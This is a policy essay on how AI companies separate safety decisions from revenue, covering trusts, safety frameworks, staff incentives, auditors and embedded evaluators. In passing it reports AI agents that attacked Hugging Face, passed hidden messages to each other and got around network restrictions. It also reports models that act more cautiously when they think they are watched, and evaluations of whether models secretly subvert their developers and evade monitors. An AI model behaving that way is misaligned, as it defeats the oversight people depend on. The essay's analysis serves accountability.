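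Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but the board's recommendations about accounts, policies and product design are only advice, which Meta must answer but needn't follow. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but could not reverse them.

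Meta's compliance with rulings on individual posts is weak evidence that AI companies would obey binding decisions about releases. Each ruling affects one post among billions, so Meta could accept them all without losing noticeable revenue. A binding decision to hold back a frontier model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. AI developers could easily let an outside board rule on matters that barely affect revenue, such as whether they were right to close a customer's account, while keeping release decisions for themselves.

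The funding is worth copying, with one change. A fixed sum protects the board from punishment today, but it eventually runs out, and members who want the board to survive may hesitate to offend the company that must replenish it. A developer could instead promise a yearly payment for ten years or a set percentage of revenue. A percentage would also let the board's budget grow with the company.

### Overseers who answer to nobody

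Protecting overseers from a company's managers and investors can leave them answerable to nobody. Anthropic's trustees pick their own successors and most of the directors of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, yet no voter, customer or ordinary shareholder can dismiss them. They might become lazy, or too friendly with the founders they see regularly. They might hold back a useful medical model out of excessive caution, and the patients it could have helped would have no say. Anthropic has criticized public benefit status for not making directors accountable to the public, but the same is true of its trustees.

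This objection has force, and Anthropic's failsafe is one answer to it. If the trustees behave badly enough, founders and employees can overrule them. But those people would also benefit from removing trustees whose good decisions hurt the company. Because they could use the override against an unwelcome safety decision as well as an abuse of power, the better remedies keep overseers accountable to someone who doesn't profit from releasing the model.

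Fixed terms are the simplest remedy. If five trustees served single five-year terms, with one seat opening each year, a bad trustee would leave within five years, but a hostile company would need three years to replace a majority. Longer terms would slow such a takeover further, but would also keep bad trustees in office longer. Fixed terms also change little if trustees always choose successors who think as they do, so an outside institution, such as a court or a group of universities, could fill one or two of the seats.

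Overseers could also publish their reasons. Meta's Oversight Board does this in every full decision, which lets critics see when it contradicts itself or ignores evidence. Anthropic's trustees could explain each year why they kept or replaced their directors and what they asked the company about safety. Some details would have to stay secret, especially those that could help someone misuse a model, but a trustee can usually say she was worried about biological weapons without describing how to make one. Publishing reasons doesn't by itself remove a bad overseer, but it gives others grounds to act and makes it harder for an overseer to do nothing for years unnoticed.

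The last remedy is removal for cause by an outside body. The trust's rules could let a judge remove a trustee who took bribes, hid a financial interest or persistently failed to do the job, and forbid removal over a disagreement about risk. A judge would be a safer choice than a minister or the president. If President Trump had been able to dismiss Anthropic's trustees during the dispute over government use of its models, he could have used that power to pressure the company. Courts are slow, but that matters less here than it would for a release decision, because an unfit trustee can do only limited harm while the other four remain.

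## Safety frameworks, reporting lines and pay inside the company

Employees choose the tests, judge the results and design the safeguards long before any director votes. To keep revenue from influencing this work, a company can write its rules before a launch is at stake and arrange supervision and pay so that nobody is penalized for applying them.

### Deciding before anyone knows the cost

A safety framework can separate safety decisions from revenue decisions in time. Suppose that in January a company adopts a framework under which any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking exercises stays unreleased until it has stronger safeguards. Nobody knows yet which model will reach that threshold, or what a rival will be selling when it does. In September a finished model completes 55% of the exercises, and waiting will cost $400 million. The sales staff can't easily argue that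 55% is harmless, because the company set the threshold when nobody had a launch to protect.

The rule makes honest estimates of danger easier, but it doesn't change what the company gains or loses. If the next model had one chance in four of reaching the threshold, the rule's expected cost in January was $100 million (a quarter of $400 million), and the company's expected saving from fewer accidents was $50 million (a quarter of the $200 million in the earlier example). A company guided only by its finances would reject the rule in January, just as it would reject the delay in September. It would adopt the rule only if the promise brought other benefits, such as better recruits or similar promises from rivals. By September it would already have much of that benefit, and it could save $200 million by rewriting the rule.

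Vague thresholds are weaker still, because someone has to interpret them at launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses automated tests with scores set in advance, but treats those scores as indications and leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained, without specifying which tests would decide the question. Anthropic had stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 because they could miss new dangers or be too strict. The reason is fair, since a test written for the models of 2023 would reveal little about those of 2026. But the change moves much of the judgment back to launch, when a delay costs the company money.

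Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to settle on a definition early. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. "Dramatically" means twice the normal rate, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

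Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed an older version of this threshold. It revised the wording in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic explained that steady progress might well stay steady, and that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration. The new definition may be better, but Anthropic wrote it when its own models were close enough to the old threshold that the wording could affect whether they counted as crossing it.

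### Who recommends, who decides and who can make exceptions

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions, but the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. The advisory group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

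Under the framework, the group must keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible if two safeguards work equally well and one is less disruptive. But it also gives the group a reason to consider the launch schedule, which a separate adviser shouldn't have to protect. The role of outside checks on the group is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves open who chooses which determinations are reviewed.

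At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision. The officer also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and checks that major contracts comply with it.

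The board and the trust have a stronger role when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model and a major part of its reasoning is that rivals' models already create most of the danger. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto, but the board only has to consult them when it changes the policy, so it could remove this power without their consent.

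Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council were responsible for approving its response to a dangerous capability. Google revised the framework that September. Committees make it harder for one executive to force a release through, but also harder to say who was responsible. Because Google earns most of its money from advertising, delaying a single model threatens less of its revenue than it would at a company that depends on selling AI.

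### The company can rewrite its own rules

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It still publishes goals for its safety work but describes them as public targets rather than hard commitments.

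The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving a model able to automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead. For example, if it is six months ahead of its rivals and needs eight months to make the model safe, it must wait at first. But if it considers a one-month lead insignificant, the duty to wait ends after five months, before the safety work is finished. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic must match.

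Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, where commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so. The company could always choose to pause, and the old promise mattered because it removed the option to continue.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thought people had too easily come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast." He is right about the text of the old policy, which even allowed temporary measures when Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. But this also means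 that the separation lasted only as long as the company wanted it to.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions strengthened oversight, such as the one in April 2026 that entitled the Long-Term Benefit Trust to regular briefings. Others came at times that suited the company. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard had to stop. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users, and that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. Even if that was correct, when a company changes a standard in the same month as a launch, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting the standard or weakening it to meet the launch date.

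OpenAI promised in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It gave GPT-6 Astra that rating on 1 September 2026 without having done so, as Not For Private Gain noted. The company had announced a rewrite in August. Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, shows that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. It was therefore designing safeguards for its most dangerous model after it had built the model and could see what the safeguards would cost.

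OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this new framework, which is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models that customers can use, while the older one also applies to some that only employees use. The new one also lacks the older one's requirement for extra safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. OpenAI can publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, whereas Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

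The campaigners were mostly right to call the new document watered down, but they overstated one contrast. They complained that OpenAI now only "may" seek outside input, but the older Preparedness Framework also promises outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. If so, the company's strictest promises are in the document it can break with the fewest consequences.

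### Does pausing alone help careless rivals?

Anthropic gives a serious reason for dropping its pledge. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused may lose the money, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

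OpenAI's framework has a related exception that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind likewise warned that it might not follow its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones.

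OpenAI's exception could let the least careful company lower standards across the industry, even if everyone followed it. Suppose two careful developers' safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a careless rival's stop 50%. Criminals can already use the rival's model, so each careful developer may conclude that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. Both could then drop to 55% and still truthfully claim to be more protective than the rival.

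The competition argument works only for a company that is more careful than whoever would overtake it. If two companies each call the other less careful, at least one of them is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves how close and how careless their rivals are, and managers at both companies have a financial reason to judge those rivals very close and very careless.

Recent delays suggest that AI companies can withstand a short pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around its network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch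 article. OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position, but both companies remained among the industry's leaders at the end of November.

This evidence is limited. Anthropic said its decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Two leading companies that slow down in the same few months also lose less ground to each other than one would lose by slowing down alone. And a few weeks of waiting don't show what would happen if a company stopped for a year. Competition is a much stronger argument against a pause that long, because rivals would have time to train new models and hire away the company's researchers.

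The argument therefore justifies dropping a promise to pause for as long as necessary, but it doesn't justify having no promise to pause in a close race. Anthropic could have promised to wait up to eight weeks to fix a known weakness, whatever its rivals did, and made only longer pauses depend on them. The limit would keep the company from falling far behind, and the promise would still stop it from releasing a dangerous model to save three weeks.

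Common standards would go further. OpenAI complained that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman have proposed shared limits on capability so companies that take more precautions aren't at a disadvantage. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Supervisors, budgets and the Preparedness team

The people who apply a safety framework report to managers, who decide whether to promote them and which of their concerns to pass on. If the head of safety reports to the executive responsible for launches, that executive can soften a warning without overruling anyone. The executive can ask for another test, call the result preliminary, or give the next important project to someone more accommodating.

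In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quoted the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the newspaper's account, then added the denial and noted that the newspaper hadn't withdrawn its report.

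In both accounts, OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. They differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists in any useful sense. Constantin warned in the original article that no single team now saw the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. The reports show that OpenAI reorganised the work, but not that it stopped assessing catastrophic risk.

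The timing was still bad, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before, and the previous head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack. But OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer in the same period, so the turnover wasn't confined to safety. OpenAI didn't say in its statement whom Jain reports to or whether that person is also responsible for product launches, which would reveal more about her independence than the name of the team.

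A safety team also needs computing power that other teams in the company can't take back. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team on long-term AI risks 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get enough. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

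A safety team with a reserved share of the company's chips, such as 5%, can extend a worrying test by two weeks on its own authority. Without that share, it must persuade a manager to take chips from paying customers before it has the results that would justify the request. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to its policy, but the policy sets no minimum. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety goals can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and it publishes the goals for that reason.

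### What company stock does to a safety researcher

Developers pay many employees partly in stock, including the people who can recommend a delay. The effect on their judgment is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a safety researcher owns $4 million of stock in a company worth $1.3 trillion. A delay that costs the company $400 million lowers its value by about 0.03%, so she loses about $1,200. The delay also reduces the company's expected accident costs by $200 million, and her share of that saving is about $600. Her net loss is therefore about $600, and few people would hide a danger to avoid losing that amount.

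Her stock could even make her more cautious. If an accident would destroy the company, a delay that reduced the accident's probability by one percentage point would be worth $40,000 to her.

The incentive grows when a decision could affect a stock sale. OpenAI recently completed a share buyback of nearly $7 billion that valued the company at $852 billion, and ETV Bharat reported that a listing could value it at up to $1 trillion. A researcher with $4 million of stock at the buyback price would gain about $700,000 from a listing at $1 trillion, assuming no new shares diluted her holding. If she issued a public warning a month before the listing, she could put that money at risk. Her colleagues would have similar sums at stake, and she would have to keep working with them.

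Senior people have much larger holdings. Anthropic gave the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to one of its founders, Jared Kaplan, in 2024. With a founder's stake of about $20 billion, he would lose about $6 million on paper from the $400 million delay. He may care far more about safety than about that sum, and the arrangement depends on him doing so.

A company could instead pay its safety staff in cash equal to the value of the stock it would have granted. But they would miss the gains if the share price rose, and the best safety researchers may ask to transfer if they see colleagues on other teams become rich. The company would probably have to pay a premium to keep them. It could afford this for a few dozen people with influence over releases, but the premium would be harder to justify for hundreds of researchers who don't vote on releases.

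### What happened when banks separated their analysts

Investment banks have already tried this kind of separation. Their analysts publish research on companies and advise investors to buy or sell the shares. The same banks earn large fees when those companies issue shares or buy other companies. Before 2002, a bank could reward an analyst for helping to win this business, so an analyst who wrote a harsh report could lose a bonus and the bank could lose a client. In 2002, New York's attorney general published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts disparaged internet stocks they were recommending to the public.

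Section 501 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act called for rules that stop investment bankers from approving research before publication. Officials outside investment banking must supervise the analysts and conduct the evaluations used to set their pay. The section also bans retaliation against an analyst whose unfavourable report harms a banking relationship.

The Global Settlement of April 2003 went further for ten large firms, which agreed to pay about $1.4 billion. They had to cut the link between analysts' pay and banking revenue, and senior management had to set the research budget without the bankers' input. Analysts could no longer help pitch for banking business, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to attend many of their conversations with bankers. These terms address weak points that also exist in an AI company, in a safety researcher's supervision, bonus, budget and daily contact with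 the people who want to launch.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts whose banks had business ties to a company with analysts whose banks didn't. After the reforms, the analysts with ties were no longer more likely to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Because both groups had lived through the same stock market crash, this comparison is more convincing than a count of "buy" ratings, which might have fallen after the crash even without the reforms.

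The study also found that recommendations as a whole became less informative to investors. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, judging by share price reactions, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Many firms had replaced five ratings with three at about the same time, which may explain part of the loss, because a coarser scale hides differences between companies. The separation may also have deprived analysts of useful contact with bankers. The study can't fully distinguish these causes.

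New rules on pay and supervision can remove a measurable bias within a few years, which is encouraging for AI companies. But people stayed reluctant to deliver bad news even after the rules removed the most obvious financial reason to withhold it. A safety researcher who can no longer lose a bonus may still hesitate to tell friends that two years of their work must wait.

### Separate safety teams or safety staff in every team?

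Supporters of integration argue that product engineers see problems while they are still easy to fix. An engineer designing an AI agent can restrict its access to the internet in an afternoon. A separate team that first examines the finished product may have to demand a month of rebuilding, and the prospect of that delay makes a refusal less likely. Engineers may also tell a colleague about a strange result that they wouldn't put in a report to an inspector.

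In May, before the Hugging Face attack, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents meant to work separately were leaving each other messages, but didn't understand their significance. On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required." OpenAI patched a server that the agents had crashed on 4 July and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The people nearest to the problem saw it two months early, but they needed someone who could recognise the pattern across teams and had no reason to keep the tests on schedule.

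No public evidence shows that anyone let the tests continue for commercial reasons. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability," ITPro reported, but no court has tested the claim. A separate team might also have missed the danger, or learned about it later. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That solves the engineering problem, but an employee who sees something odd also has to know that she may give the order and won't have to defend the lost work at her next performance review.

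A company can keep most of the benefits of both designs if safety researchers sit with the engineers, read the same messages and join the same meetings, while a head of safety outside the product organisation sets their pay and decides on their promotions. A small central group would compare incidents across teams and judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. This would avoid the banks' rule that a chaperone attend conversations. Such a rule could do real harm in a laboratory where most useful warnings begin as casual remarks.

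OpenAI's reorganised Preparedness work could develop into such an arrangement, since its subject leaders work within existing teams but report to the head of safety. It would fail if the product managers they work with controlled their bonuses and computing power, or if the head of safety needed a launch executive's approval to warn the chief executive.

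## Internal audit, outside evaluators and staff who raise concerns

Directors work part-time, and most of what they know about a model comes from papers that management prepares. For example, a new model might fail two of its twelve safety tests. The launch team could then change the settings, rerun those two tests and get passes, and the board would read that the model passed twelve tests. That statement would be accurate, and no director could discover the initial failures by reading it more carefully.

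Companies' three usual remedies are internal auditors, outside evaluators and employees who can safely raise concerns. An internal auditor can compare the board's paper with the test records and find that there were fourteen runs, not the twelve reported. An outside evaluator can test the model and may discover that none of the twelve tests measured its most dangerous ability. An employee who was in the room may know that the team changed the settings because the launch was nine days away, which would not show up in the records or in tests of the model. But the auditor may not recognise a badly designed test, the evaluator may never see the failed runs, and the employee may know only one part of the project.

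### The three-lines model

Many large companies manage risk using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. Operating staff run the controls as part of their ordinary work. Risk staff set rules and advise and challenge the operating staff. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board as well as to management.

At an AI developer, the operating staff are the engineers and researchers who train and test models. Risk staff judge whether a test score indicates danger and whether the safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Internal auditors would check whether the team ran every test that the safety framework requires, whether the advisory group saw the failures, and whether anyone installed the safeguard that management promised three months ago. They wouldn't make the risk staff's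 judgments themselves. They also shouldn't design safeguards, because they would later have to audit their own work.

In 2002, WorldCom's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, became suspicious of how the telephone company recorded its capital spending. She reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who asked her to postpone the work. She carried on and took her findings to the chairman of the audit committee, and in June WorldCom admitted that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Cooper succeeded because she had access to the accounting system and because the committee would hear her without Sullivan's permission.

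Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has argued since 2023 that frontier developers need internal auditors too. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he points out that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers did not seem to follow other industries' best practices for managing risk. An audit team could find controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive concerns from employees. Schuett considers this an obvious first step that developers shouldn't skip, but doesn't claim it would be enough.

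He also concedes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. This last problem is probably the worst at an AI company. An auditor needs little expertise to confirm that a team ran a test, but she needs to be an experienced AI researcher to see that the team stopped it two days too early. Such a person could earn far more by building models, and her natural next job would be in a department she has audited. A developer could lend researchers to the audit team for two years and forbid them to examine their old colleagues' work, but they would still have to return to those colleagues afterwards.

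Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta have company-wide internal audit departments that answer to their boards' audit committees, but they have said little about whether these auditors examine safety tests on AI models. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal audit, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have described an internal audit team for model safety in any detail, although both promised an internal checking team when they signed the White House Accord. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide what to do with each model, so he can't serve as an independent check on those decisions.

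### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release, with whatever access the developer gave them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that it reported these evaluators' findings "where possible and relevant." Evaluators also couldn't always publish without the developer's approval. When the nonprofit METR (2026) released its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

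After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company for a time instead of testing its models from a distance. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to |
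| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only employees use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed, and Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes them at length. A team of six will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted subversion while employees were using it, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will see selected models, training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. It will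 publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from these reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. For instance, if Apollo found that a monitoring system missed 30% of one kind of sabotage, and the evidence would show attackers how to evade the system, Apollo could presumably publish the finding without the evidence and tell readers that they can't check it. This is a reasonable compromise as long as OpenAI rarely asks for evidence to be removed.

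The limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before it discusses anything substantive with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

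The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, because one employee's account may be wrong. But Apollo could check the account without first telling OpenAI who wants to talk. In the twelve-test example, the employee who knew why the team had changed the settings could not explain it privately to Apollo. She could only hope that Apollo would find the failed runs and ask an approved colleague about them.

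Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Messages from the week before a launch would often be the best record of why a team acted as it did. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

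METR may set its own priorities, but only within the one training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR will also assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models if the two can agree on the scope. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow their six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release models. That study would relate more directly to whether revenue influences those decisions.

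thezvi pointed out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could confirm that a test was excellent and never learn that management had ignored the result. Internal auditors are supposed to check for this kind of failure.

OpenAI's agreements are worth having, but they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised because they allow conversations only with approved staff, for six weeks, about one subject.

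### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic has come closer to what Altman promised than OpenAI has. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

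Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. METR's right to examine company practices is especially valuable because OpenAI's agreements largely exclude such practices.

METR can't see customers' data or legally privileged documents, and it normally can't see the models' architecture, the way their internal parts fit together. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its rivals could leak the architecture. The worry is fair, but withholding these details could matter for safety, because a change in architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Anthropic says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough.

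Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could say. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

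Outsiders can find serious problems before they cause a disaster, even with limited access. METR's *Updates* record that in March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and published a similar result in October.

Broader questions take longer to answer. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. A review can also come too late to inform a decision. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 5 November. Unless METR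 had given Anthropic its views earlier, the review could not improve the decision that the August report supported, though it could improve the next one.

Models can also behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 Transluce found frontier models were somewhat more cautious when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees, though the average effect was small. An evaluator working inside the company may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public will, and will have to disguise some of her tests.

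### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves individual members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company. A developer can therefore exclude the people it expects to be most critical.

Paying the evaluator creates another conflict, even if nobody ever threatens her. Imagine that a firm earns $2 million from a six-week study and could earn $8 million more from later studies for the same developer. If a harsh report would lower its chance of getting that work from 90% to 50%, the report costs the firm

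(0.9 − 0.5) × $8 million = $3.2 million

on average, which is more than it earned by writing it.

METR avoids part of this problem. It doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But much of its work depends on access to models and free use of them, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic provide and could withdraw. OpenAI's first engagements with evaluators are so short that it could drop a troublesome evaluator by not arranging a second engagement, without having to cancel the first.

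Some of the other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relayed. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work for OpenAI still looks more like consulting than inspection, since it helps debug the models it studies. Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, so a damning report on Claude could hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt.

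AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, would rule out such arrangements. The letter says developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. It also says evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and the right to speak to the company's board promptly and without filtering. If OpenAI's assessors had that right, its Safety and Security Committee, which has no known staff, could ask them directly whether management's summary was fair.

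Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity in September, and Transluce accepted much narrower access in November. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access, resources and influence on real decisions. Both organisations may have been right to sign with OpenAI anyway, since they can learn more from limited access than from none. But their bargaining position was weak, because OpenAI could go ahead without them and controlled access to its unreleased models.

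The White House Accord requires outside assessment but doesn't define who is independent enough to do it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a critical gap and suggested minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the evaluators' work. Her firm sells AI assessments and could gain from such rules, but they would help readers tell a thorough examination from a narrow one.

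Even evaluators with no financial conflict may find it hard to stay detached. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks and come to see employees as friends. But he also argued that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Auditors could keep that access and stay more detached by changing the embedded team every year or so, much as the lead partner on a company's audit must change after five years, and by having colleagues who never worked on site review the report.

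Anthropic compares its arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, keep them out or dismiss them. Even without a law, a board committee could sign the evaluator's contract, set a fixed budget for two or three years and hold the sole power to end the work, so that the chief executive could complain about an evaluator but couldn't dismiss her.

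### What the law protects

Unlike outside evaluators, employees already have access to the company, and they often notice wrongdoing before anyone else. In their study of corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed about 17% of the cases. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that, as a result, they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

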